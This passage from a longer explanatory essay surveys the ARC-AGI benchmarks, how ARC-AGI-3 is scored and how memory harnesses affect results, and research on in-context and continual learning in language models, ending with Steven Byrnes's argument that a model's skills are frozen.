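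ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its rules take more steps to work out. People need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the second test, which has 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks and 240 tasks that the foundation keeps hidden. A solver may make two attempts at each test input. Entries to the annual competition run on the hidden tasks without internet access, on four fairly modest graphics processors, for at most twelve hours.

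The foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 on a panel of over 400 people with no training in it, to make sure that people could solve every task. It describes the tasks as 100% solvable by humans, but eWeek reported a panel average of 60% at launch. Both figures are right, because each task was solved by at least one member of the panel, but a typical member failed many of them.

Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The earlier models had answered more or less at once, whereas o3 first produced a long chain of reasoning in which it could try out a rule and drop it. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no GPT model had before, although OpenAI had trained it on the public puzzles.

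ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI systems for less than two years. The best competition entry in 2025 scored 24%. On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%, led by Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model at 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). GPT-6.2, a commercial model, had already reached 95.8%.

How much of this was learning during the test is uncertain. The puzzles have a fixed format and a program can check the answers, so a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of puzzles, then train it on the reasoning that succeeded. A hidden puzzle may then be new in its details but closely resemble many the model has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on its next test, suggests that this may have happened, whether by accident or deliberately. ARC stores colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated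 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the code. This shows that the model had seen ARC data in training, but not how much the data helped.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. At each turn, the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last move, or select a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says there are no instructions, rules or stated goals. The official prompt only tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win. The agent has to discover what the keys do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

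The designers tried to keep prior knowledge out. The games contain no letters, digits or recognisable pictures such as a key, and green doesn't mean "go". The designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Random play may solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries. Only 25 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, and testers use them on commercial models through the companies' servers, at a small risk of leaks. A further 55 are fully private and are used for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

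Ten members of the public tried each candidate game without instructions at a test centre in San Francisco. The designers kept a game only if at least two people finished it. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. A typical attempt took 7.4 minutes.

The scoring follows Chollet's idea of efficiency. For each level an agent completes,

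level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, the median number among the people who completed that level. The technical report prints the square outside the bracket, which would allow scores of up to 132%. Its text gives the limit as 115%, however, and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, has the square inside.

Suppose that people who finished level 4 of a five-level game took a median of 20 actions, and an agent took 25. Then h ÷ a is 0.8 and the level score is 0.8², or 64%. If the agent had taken 40 actions, it would have scored 25%. If it had found a shortcut and taken 10, the formula would give 400%, but the limit reduces that to 115%. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 4 carries 4/15 of the game's score and the agent's 64% adds about 17 percentage points. Unfinished levels score zero, so an agent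 that finishes only the first four levels can get at most 10/15 for the game, however fast it was. To save money, testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, when it could earn at most 4% for that level.

The baseline leaves out people who gave up, so 100% is a higher standard than "as good as a person". OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

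### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the other three on the official list scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The next two releases, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet says that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

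Scores began to rise in the summer. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6, dated 9 July, at 7.78%, the score of its largest version, Sol. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this figure scandalous for a model that was refuting mathematical conjectures. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the model its observations and carries out its moves, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

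According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with those memory features needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised the foundation's staff, who had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even on games they could finish. They found instead that leading models make almost no progress until they work out how a game operates, and then need about as many actions as a person.

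Astra's notes make it hard to attribute the result to luck or blind search. It devised a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it still had to make. In a separate trial, it played a maze game with guards using a harness that let it run code. It wrote a program to find routes, then added the combat rules, and then modelled the guards' patrols as it encountered them. It also checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The foundation doesn't compare these runs with the human results because the people had no computer to program.

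The comparison with people leaves out a lot. It counts moves in the game but not the thinking between them. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. In Chollet's terms, the action count measures experience but not priors. The designers tried to make priors useless by keeping words and familiar symbols out of the games. But a model trained on most of what people have written about computer games, and on the code of many of them, probably still has ideas about what a game might require, as do people who grew up playing them.

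### What the model may remember

Astra's two scores are 37 points apart because the harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next. The weights don't change in either case, so everything the model learns about a game has to be in its context window. The argument began before Astra, with the much lower scores of July.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 screens at most, since each screen has 4,096 cells. OpenAI turned on two settings that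 it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

The foundation was wary of harnesses because it had seen researchers build them around a few public games, and the results did not carry over. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness can contain so much human advice that the score reflects the cleverness of whoever wrote it. As an extreme demonstration, the foundation released one that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

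By September the foundation was testing both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever visible notes it chooses to write. The other, which it calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the private reasoning and uses the company's method of compaction. The latest models differ much more with the standard harness:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
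| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(The foundation's results list gives Claude's 97.7% without naming the harness, but it is well above the standard score that Faisal reports.)

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats every company's model alike and gives each one all the information it needs to solve the game. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down. Outsiders also cannot see what a model carries over in its private reasoning. The harness tests a skill that people need when they hand a half-finished job to a colleague, and the models clearly differ in it.

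The human testers, however, kept their memories. They would surely have done worse if someone had wiped their thoughts after each key press and given them back only their notes. Keeping a model's reasoning also gives it no information about the games, whereas the Duke harness did. OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning kept, and its customers use them that way. The technical report had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning already had.

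Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that the standard score partly measures forgetting. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and 17.5% with a little reasoning, which is odd if reasoning helps. This is possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, the odd result disappeared, and Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level.

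The Provider Adapter score better measures how well a system learns a new task during use, because a low score with the standard harness could mean either that the model failed to learn or that it learned and then lost the result. The standard score is still more useful for ranking the leading systems, because their Provider Adapter scores are now close together.

Further down the list, ARC-AGI-3 does separate models that score alike on the older tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude scores 72.44% and Inkling scores 2.55%. ARC Prize doesn't say which harness each model used, so some of that gap may come from memory, but on present evidence harness differences of 16 to 48 points can't account for all 70 points. Someone who looked only at the older tests would think the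 two models were about equally good at learning something new.

### A puzzle solver that cannot read

In September 2026, a very small model exposed a flaw in the reasoning behind using new puzzles to test whether a system is general. Such tests are supposed to differ from chess because a system can't be built in advance for a puzzle it hasn't seen. Deep Blue could play only chess, and nobody thought its results made it general.

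Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading chatbot. The company trained it from scratch on ARC data alone. Its vocabulary has 14 tokens, ten for colours and four for punctuation such as the end of a row, so it cannot read English. With two attempts at each task, it solved about 76% of the 400 or so public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Its score is close to the 75.7% that drew wide attention to o3 less than two years earlier, though o3 was tested on a different, hidden set of tasks.

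Much of the success came from building the structure of the puzzles into the system. Every token carries its row and column, so the model doesn't have to learn that the text represents a grid. During training the developers recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged the grids, which taught the model that a rule usually still holds after such changes. To answer a puzzle, the system generates candidate answers from several transformed versions of it, discards those that break a pattern common to all the examples, and ranks the rest.

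The training data also included the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, though not the scored answers. The rules allow this, but it means some of the learning happened during training. Testing the model on new puzzles under the same conditions would require training it again.

Other small systems have had similar results. ARC Prize gave its 2025 paper award to a model with about 7 million weights that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports almost the same score and notes that every concept needed in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. The evaluation puzzles combine a fairly small set of familiar ideas in new ways. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks without a neural network, by searching for short programs that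 fit the examples. Cognizant's model scored about 17% on that harder test, which suggests that its performance drops quickly as the rules become more complex.

All of this is legitimate and consistent with Chollet's definition, which measures intelligence over a scope of tasks. If the scope is as small as coloured grids, a model that starts from random weights and sees only ARC data may well be a more efficient learner than GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on trillions of tokens. A system can therefore be good at learning new tasks and still be narrow, if all the tasks it can learn are of one kind. To count as general, it must be able to learn many kinds of task during use, which again raises the problem of choosing which tasks to count.

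The argument also applies to the people competing for the prize. Simon Frieder, who worked with Chen on the winning system, says in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* that the decisive question is how efficiently an AI learns to solve new tasks, not how many it can solve after training. The competition tests this efficiency within a single family of puzzles, and an entry can win without being able to do anything else.

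A correct answer can also mislead about what the solver has learned. *PotARCin* (2026) checks five separate dimensions of skill on each puzzle. On the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting passed each dimension between 74% and 85% of the time, but passed all five on only 46.6% of the tasks. The best model in that comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed all five on 58.2%. We would normally assume that a person who solved a puzzle had grasped the rule and could use it in other ways. For these models, that assumption fails about half the time, even on puzzles that have been public for years.

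### After a perfect score

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be proof of AGI, and it now cites the test's limited scope. The games all use the same format, with a small screen and a few controls. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. An office job has none of these properties, and a new employee may spend the first month finding out what the goal is.

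The small ARC-only model makes this caution look sensible. Still, it is uncomfortable that high scores in September settle so little when low scores in March counted heavily against the machines. The foundation's technical report openly describes the gap between AI and human-level ability as a moving target that requires new versions of the test as models improve. On that approach, a low score can show that a system isn't yet general, but a high score shows only that a harder test is needed. The series could end only if the designers ran out of tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines.

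The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may not be a test of that kind. The foundation hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones. The organisers think leading models can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example.

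Inventing is different from learning, though. Most people can pick up an unfamiliar card game in an evening, but very few ever invent one that others want to play. The earlier tests could base their standard on how ordinary members of the public performed, and it isn't obvious that ARC-AGI-4 can do the same. If most people who try its tasks fail, a machine could also fail and still learn as well as a person does.

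## How a trained model learns during use and what it keeps

GPT-6 Astra worked out dozens of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights, so training must have given it a way to learn while its weights stay fixed. Small experiments show that, within limits, practice on enough different tasks can produce the ability to learn new ones. Wide task coverage can therefore lead to runtime learning, which raises doubt about treating the two as separate senses of "general". But most of what a model learns during use disappears when the conversation ends, and the methods for preserving it work unevenly.

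### Learning from examples in the prompt

Suppose a user types "plum → m, chair → r, garden →" and the model continues the text. The software splits this into tokens, and the model represents each token by a long list of numbers, its activations. These pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position take in information from earlier positions. The activations at the second arrow can therefore reflect what followed the first. By the last arrow, they reflect both the word "garden" and the rule that the answer is the final letter of the word before the arrow, so the model assigns most of the probability to "n" as the next token.

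If the user had typed "plum → p, chair → c, garden →", the same weights would have produced "g". The examples changed the activations, which changed the output, a process called in-context learning.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested how well GPT-3 could learn a task from its prompt. At the time, adapting a language model to a task usually meant further training on thousands of examples. GPT-3 received only an instruction, one example, or as many examples as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. It could also use a new word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. Examples generally helped large models more than small ones, though GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension.

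"Learning" may be too strong a word for the trivia result. GPT-3 can't have got the facts it needed from the examples, because a sample question about rivers doesn't contain the answer to a later question about kings. The examples probably indicated the expected length and form of an answer. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises one from its training.

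### Recognising a task or learning it

Some researchers think a model acquires all its abilities in pretraining and uses the examples in a prompt only to recognize which one it needs, a view described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gives this view some mathematical support. It assumes that the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks and proves that a model can then learn those tasks efficiently from examples, mostly by identifying them. If that is all that happens, learning at runtime only helps a model find the right task among those it already covers.

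Experiments with misleading labels suggest that large models do more than recall tasks they practised in pretraining. A tester might show a model film reviews with the labels swapped, so that every glowing review is labelled "negative". According to *Beyond the Black Box*, smaller models often ignore the swap and go by what the words usually mean. Large enough models can sort inputs correctly even when the labels are unrelated to the meaning. A model is unlikely to have practised many such tasks in pretraining, although nobody can list all the tasks that trillions of tokens contain.

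To avoid that problem, researchers turned to arithmetic, where they could control all the data the network received. Garg and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, only on regression problems. Each training sequence contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a new hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the output for another input. The trained networks did well on rules that had not appeared in training. Von Oswald and colleagues then worked out weights that make a layer carry out a step of gradient descent, the procedure that training itself uses, on the examples in the prompt. So a network with fixed weights can contain a learning procedure, though it is harder to show that trained networks contain this particular one.

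### How many tasks it takes

Garg's networks trained on an endless supply of rules, while real training data contains a limited number of tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) therefore limited the number of training tasks and asked how many different ones a network needs before it can learn others.

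Each of their tasks is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An input x is also a list of eight numbers, and the output is

y = w · x + noise

where w · x means multiplying the lists together entry by entry and adding up the results. The noise has a variance σ² of 0.25. A prompt contains up to 16 input-output pairs from one task. The researchers drew M tasks at random and trained an eight-layer network on those alone, with new inputs and noise every time. They then tested it on tasks from the whole range of possible lists, nearly all of them new to it. The largest M was 2²⁰, about a million.

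This setting lets researchers calculate the best possible strategy and compare the network with it. Which of two strategies is best depends on the tasks the network will face.

If only the M training tasks can occur, the best strategy is to average them, giving more weight to tasks that better fit the examples so far. The weight on task i is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ ÷ 2σ²), where Eᵢ is the sum of that task's squared errors on those examples. Raventós and colleagues call this weighted average the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) estimator.

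If any task can occur, the best strategy is ridge regression, which fits a rule directly to the examples:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the example inputs, one per row, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The σ²I term shrinks the estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise.

A case with one number instead of eight shows the difference. Suppose the only training tasks were "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and the new task is "multiply by 3". The examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. "Multiply by 2" has squared errors of 1 and 4, a total of 5, while "multiply by 5" has a total of 20. The dMMSE weights are therefore in the ratio e⁻¹⁰ to e⁻⁴⁰. Almost all the weight goes to "multiply by 2", so dMMSE predicts about 8 for an input of 4, and more examples of the new task would only increase that weight. Ridge regression estimates the multiplier as 15 ÷ 5.25, or about 2.86,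 and predicts 11.4 for the same input, close to the correct 12.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like dMMSE. It was excellent on tasks it had seen and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than dMMSE's did.

Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training for longer on the same set of tasks. Below the threshold, extra repetition made the network rely more on what it remembered, as one would expect. Somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the effect reversed, and more repetition made the network behave more like ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks, even the shortest of these runs showed the network each task about 3,900 times, yet it treated a new prompt as if any task were possible. This made it better at new tasks but slightly worse at the training tasks than dMMSE, which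 would have earned a lower penalty in training.

Memory takes up room, which is probably part of the explanation. The essay *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* points out that stored skills and a learning procedure can produce the same behaviour, but stored skills need more room as tasks become more varied, while a procedure stays the same size. The experiments partly support this. A smaller network crossed the threshold earlier, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised its threshold. But the network was doing more than remembering tasks vaguely, because it also beat a version of dMMSE that blurs each remembered task by the best possible amount.

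The number of tasks a network needs also grows slowly with the length of the lists. When the researchers doubled the length from 8 to 16 and then to 32, that number roughly doubled each time, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

In this setting, coverage does produce runtime learning, so the two senses of "general" are not independent. But every new task was another linear rule, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the network could learn a rule that squares its inputs. Training on varied tasks from one family produced a learner for that family, just as Cognizant's puzzle solver could learn new puzzles but could not read. Raventós and colleagues also say it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, so nobody can check whether a chatbot was trained on enough tasks to cross such a threshold.

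In later theory, learning during use still depends on training. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) separates the error of selecting the wrong task from the error of generalising badly within a task. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, derived an upper limit on a model's error that depends on the quality of the examples, the model's ability to learn from them, and how far the new task is from the training data. Researchers are still studying how different a task can be from the training data before learning fails, according to the overview *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026).

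### How well language models do it

Results were less favorable for actual language models in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025). The study tested four models on nine families of tasks about strings of symbols that follow exact rules, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Prompts included 0 to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions.

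Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, and differences between the models shrank. De Wynter argues that this satisfies the mathematical definition of learning. But the models relied on regularities in the prompt and were sensitive to test strings that departed from the examples' pattern, especially when prompted to reason step by step. They also did well on some tasks and badly on others that are formally similar. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is not a robust mechanism and suggests only a limited ability to generalise.

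The unevenness is a good reason not to infer success on one task from success on a similar one, but it is weaker evidence that the models aren't learning. People also do much better at a certain logic puzzle when it is about who is old enough to drink than when it is about letters and numbers on cards, although the logic is identical. The study is also from September 2025, well before any model could finish the games in ARC-AGI-3. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm. That also fits the regression networks, whose procedure worked on new tasks but came from training on a particular mix of old ones.

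### What is left when the context is cleared

Clearing the context window removes everything a model has learned in context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Continual learning means that a model keeps and builds on what it learns over long use, without losing earlier skills. For a language model to do this, developers have to put information back into the window or change the weights.

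The simplest method is to keep the whole history of the model's work in the context window until the window is full, though a longer history takes more computation to process. Compaction replaces the older part of the history with a summary. The model can also write notes in a notepad or memory file, and the software puts them back in the window at the next step or in the next session. Some systems keep a searchable store instead. Mem0, for example, extracts short statements from each step and later retrieves those that seem most relevant.

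All of these methods except keeping everything require guessing what will matter later. For example, a model that does the accounts for a small importer may note that a supplier charges in euros but not that the supplier writes the month before the day. The omission does no harm until an invoice dated 4/5 arrives, and by then the conversation that explained the date format is no longer available.

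Test-time training changes a model's weights during use. The software makes a practice problem out of the input it has just received and adjusts some of the weights to do better on it before the model answers. For a puzzle with three worked examples, it could hide one, train the model to produce it from the other two, and repeat this with each example in turn. For a long document, the practice problem could be predicting the document's next token. If the software then restores the old weights, the training doesn't help with the next task. The benchmark paper *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) therefore counts test-time training towards continual learning only when useful changes persist.

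### Why new learning can erase old skills

A developer could also keep training the model on whatever it encounters. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new badly damages earlier skills. *Continual Learning Exam* traces the discovery of this problem to 1989 research on networks that learned one task after another.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. Its output is a·x₁ + b·x₂. The old task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and the model does this with a = 1 and b = 1. The new task is to answer 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Since b has no effect on the new task, training changes only a, which rises to 3. The new answer is now right, but the old one has changed from 2 to 4 because nothing in the new training data penalised that change.

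The model could have done both tasks, since a = 3 and b = −1 gets both answers right. Training on the two tasks together would have found those values. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* reports that real networks can also typically do both tasks well after joint training, even when training them on the tasks one after the other makes them forget one.

The obvious way to keep a model from forgetting earlier tasks is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Developers can also penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on, or freeze the original weights and train a small extra set for each new task. Each method has a drawback. Replay, for example, requires access to the old data, and a growing collection of extra weights requires a way to choose which set to use. A company that serves all its customers with one model has another reason for caution, because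 what the model learns from one customer could affect the answers others get.

### Measuring the benefit of experience

A system that does well in its tenth week at a job may have learned from the first nine, or it may have been just as good at the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate these by running each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from problem to problem, and in the other it starts fresh each time. They calculate

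gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (best possible score − score without)

One of the six domains is an unfamiliar database of product reviews with cryptic table and column names and prices that are sometimes in cents and sometimes in dollars. The system answers 40 questions, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Suppose it needs 12 queries per question when it starts fresh, which scores 0.2, and 6 with experience, which scores 0.6. If the best possible score is 1, it has gained 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or 50%. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

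The real gains, averaged over all six domains, were smaller:

| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – |

(Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compact long histories. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons.)

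Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their figures are less clear-cut. Mem0 tied with keeping the whole history on GPT-5.4, and the notepad scored higher on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the margins of error overlap. The sequences were also only tens of problems long. In a job that lasts for months, the whole history may not fit in the model's context window, and good notes would then matter more.

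In the same table, Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and cheaper of the two Gemini models, gained considerably more from experience than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and here the margins of error don't overlap. This result bears more directly on the two senses of "general", because it shows that a model that can do more at the outset doesn't necessarily learn more during use.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the best at carrying knowledge over when conditions changed, but was slower to absorb new information. GPT-5.4 with its whole history carried over almost nothing, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. A common fault was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates weights, so their results don't show whether such a method would have done better.

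*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, uses longer and more realistic work. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments in one job, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, a chip-design team uses an old version of a processor core. The agent lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chip, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, tests their security and then writes a notice for customers, reusing its earlier results along the way. The weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes and skills throughout all 120 tasks.

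Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of the 17 combinations of model and harness, passing 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each. It passed 47.7% when it got feedback and could resubmit failed work once. It finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

These figures are weaker evidence against continual learning than they seem. An agent that had an 80% chance of passing each assignment, and neither learned nor forgot anything, would pass all five in only about a third of tasks (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Claude Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments. Among the tasks where it reached them, it passed 66% of the second, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. Its pass rate didn't decline steadily, although the tasks in which it reached later assignments were probably easier. The grading is also strict, because an assignment has about 27 requirements on average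 and failing any one of them fails the whole assignment. The automatic grader agreed with human judges on 96.9% of requirements, so a fair number of its verdicts on whole assignments could be wrong.

The exam also has no run in which agents lose their notes between tasks, a comparison that *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges is needed to measure the value of retained knowledge. The harness clearly matters. All six models that ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw did better in Hermes-Agent, where their pass rate averaged 28.2% when they could resubmit, compared with 16.8% in OpenClaw. But a harness does much more than store memories, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of memory. For now the exam measures how well agents do a long job with memory available, while the smaller benchmark by Asawa and colleagues is better evidence of how much agents learn as they work. Neither benchmark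 included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### The objection that skills are frozen

Better notes would not satisfy many critics, who hold that a fixed set of skills isn't general intelligence, however large the set. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence?* uses psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. On this account, training builds a lot of crystallised intelligence, which makes models look more adaptable than they are. The essay's author once thought that human-level scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, would mean AGI, but models reached those scores and were still mediocre at many other things.

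In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) and the discussion below it, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a language model whose training data contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

His reason is that the concepts in linear algebra build on each other. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A model has a limited number of layers in which to make sense of the textbook before it produces a token. It starts the next token at the bottom layer with the same weights, so the book is as unfamiliar as before. A student who spends months with the book changes her brain as she goes, and she becomes able to read pages that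 meant nothing to her in the first week. Even if she had her finished notes on the first day, she would still need months of study.

Another participant in the same discussion replied that notes and a long context can substitute for changed weights. A model can build up its understanding in steps. It can work out what a matrix is, write an explanation in terms it already knows, and read that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors. The software stores the activations for earlier text, and these affect each later token much as different weights would. Reinforcement learning could also train a model to write explanations that suit it and to notice when one isn't helping. The participant conceded that current models were bad at this, and claimed only that more training along the same lines might fix it.

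Byrnes answers that the model's notes are no different from a textbook. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors to it in a single pass, no notes could either. This argument is strong if the model has too few layers, but he doesn't estimate how many steps the subject requires or how much a well-written explanation could reduce them. His supporting evidence, from March 2026, is a general view among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new concepts. Models can now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open, but that doesn't refute him, because a proof may need only concepts that were already in the training data.

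Newer methods could make the dispute less important. Another participant pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026. In this method, a second network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of extra weights for the model, without a long training run. Byrnes doesn't accept this as real continual learning, but it makes the distinction between putting a document in the context and training on it less clear.

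Byrnes's test requires the model to learn an established subject from books, which thousands of students do every year. A comment on *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* suggests that people usually get their concepts from somebody else and come up with their own perhaps a few times in a lifetime. Even if that is right, it isn't an objection to the test, because the model doesn't have to invent any concepts to pass.

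Byrnes said that nobody had run his experiment, and existing benchmarks can't replace it. They test whether an agent can learn the conventions of a database or an employer, for which it already has the concepts. A proper version would use three copies of a model that was never trained on linear algebra. All three would have the textbooks in context, but one would keep no notes, another could write unlimited notes, and the third would also update its weights on the books and its own work. The test questions would have to build on the books without appearing in them. If the note-taking copy kept improving and stayed level with the one whose weights changed, notes would work as well as weight updates. If it stalled while the other kept improving, Byrnes would be right that understanding has to be in the weights.

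Removing linear algebra from the training data would be the hard part, because it turns up throughout physics, statistics and computer graphics. Removing everything that depends on it could leave a model that fails because it is poor at mathematics in general. The experimenters would need a second model that had lost an equal amount of some other mathematics, to check that the first could still learn a subject whose foundations it had kept.

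## Research-level successes beside elementary failures

Anyone who has learned linear algebra can add up a restaurant bill. People mostly learn easy skills before hard ones, because the hard skills build on the easier ones and the same person has practised both. Exams rely on this order. A doctoral physics exam has no questions about tic-tac-toe, but we would be astonished if someone who passed it kept losing at the game. People expected machines to follow the same order and master children's games long before they could pass doctoral exams.

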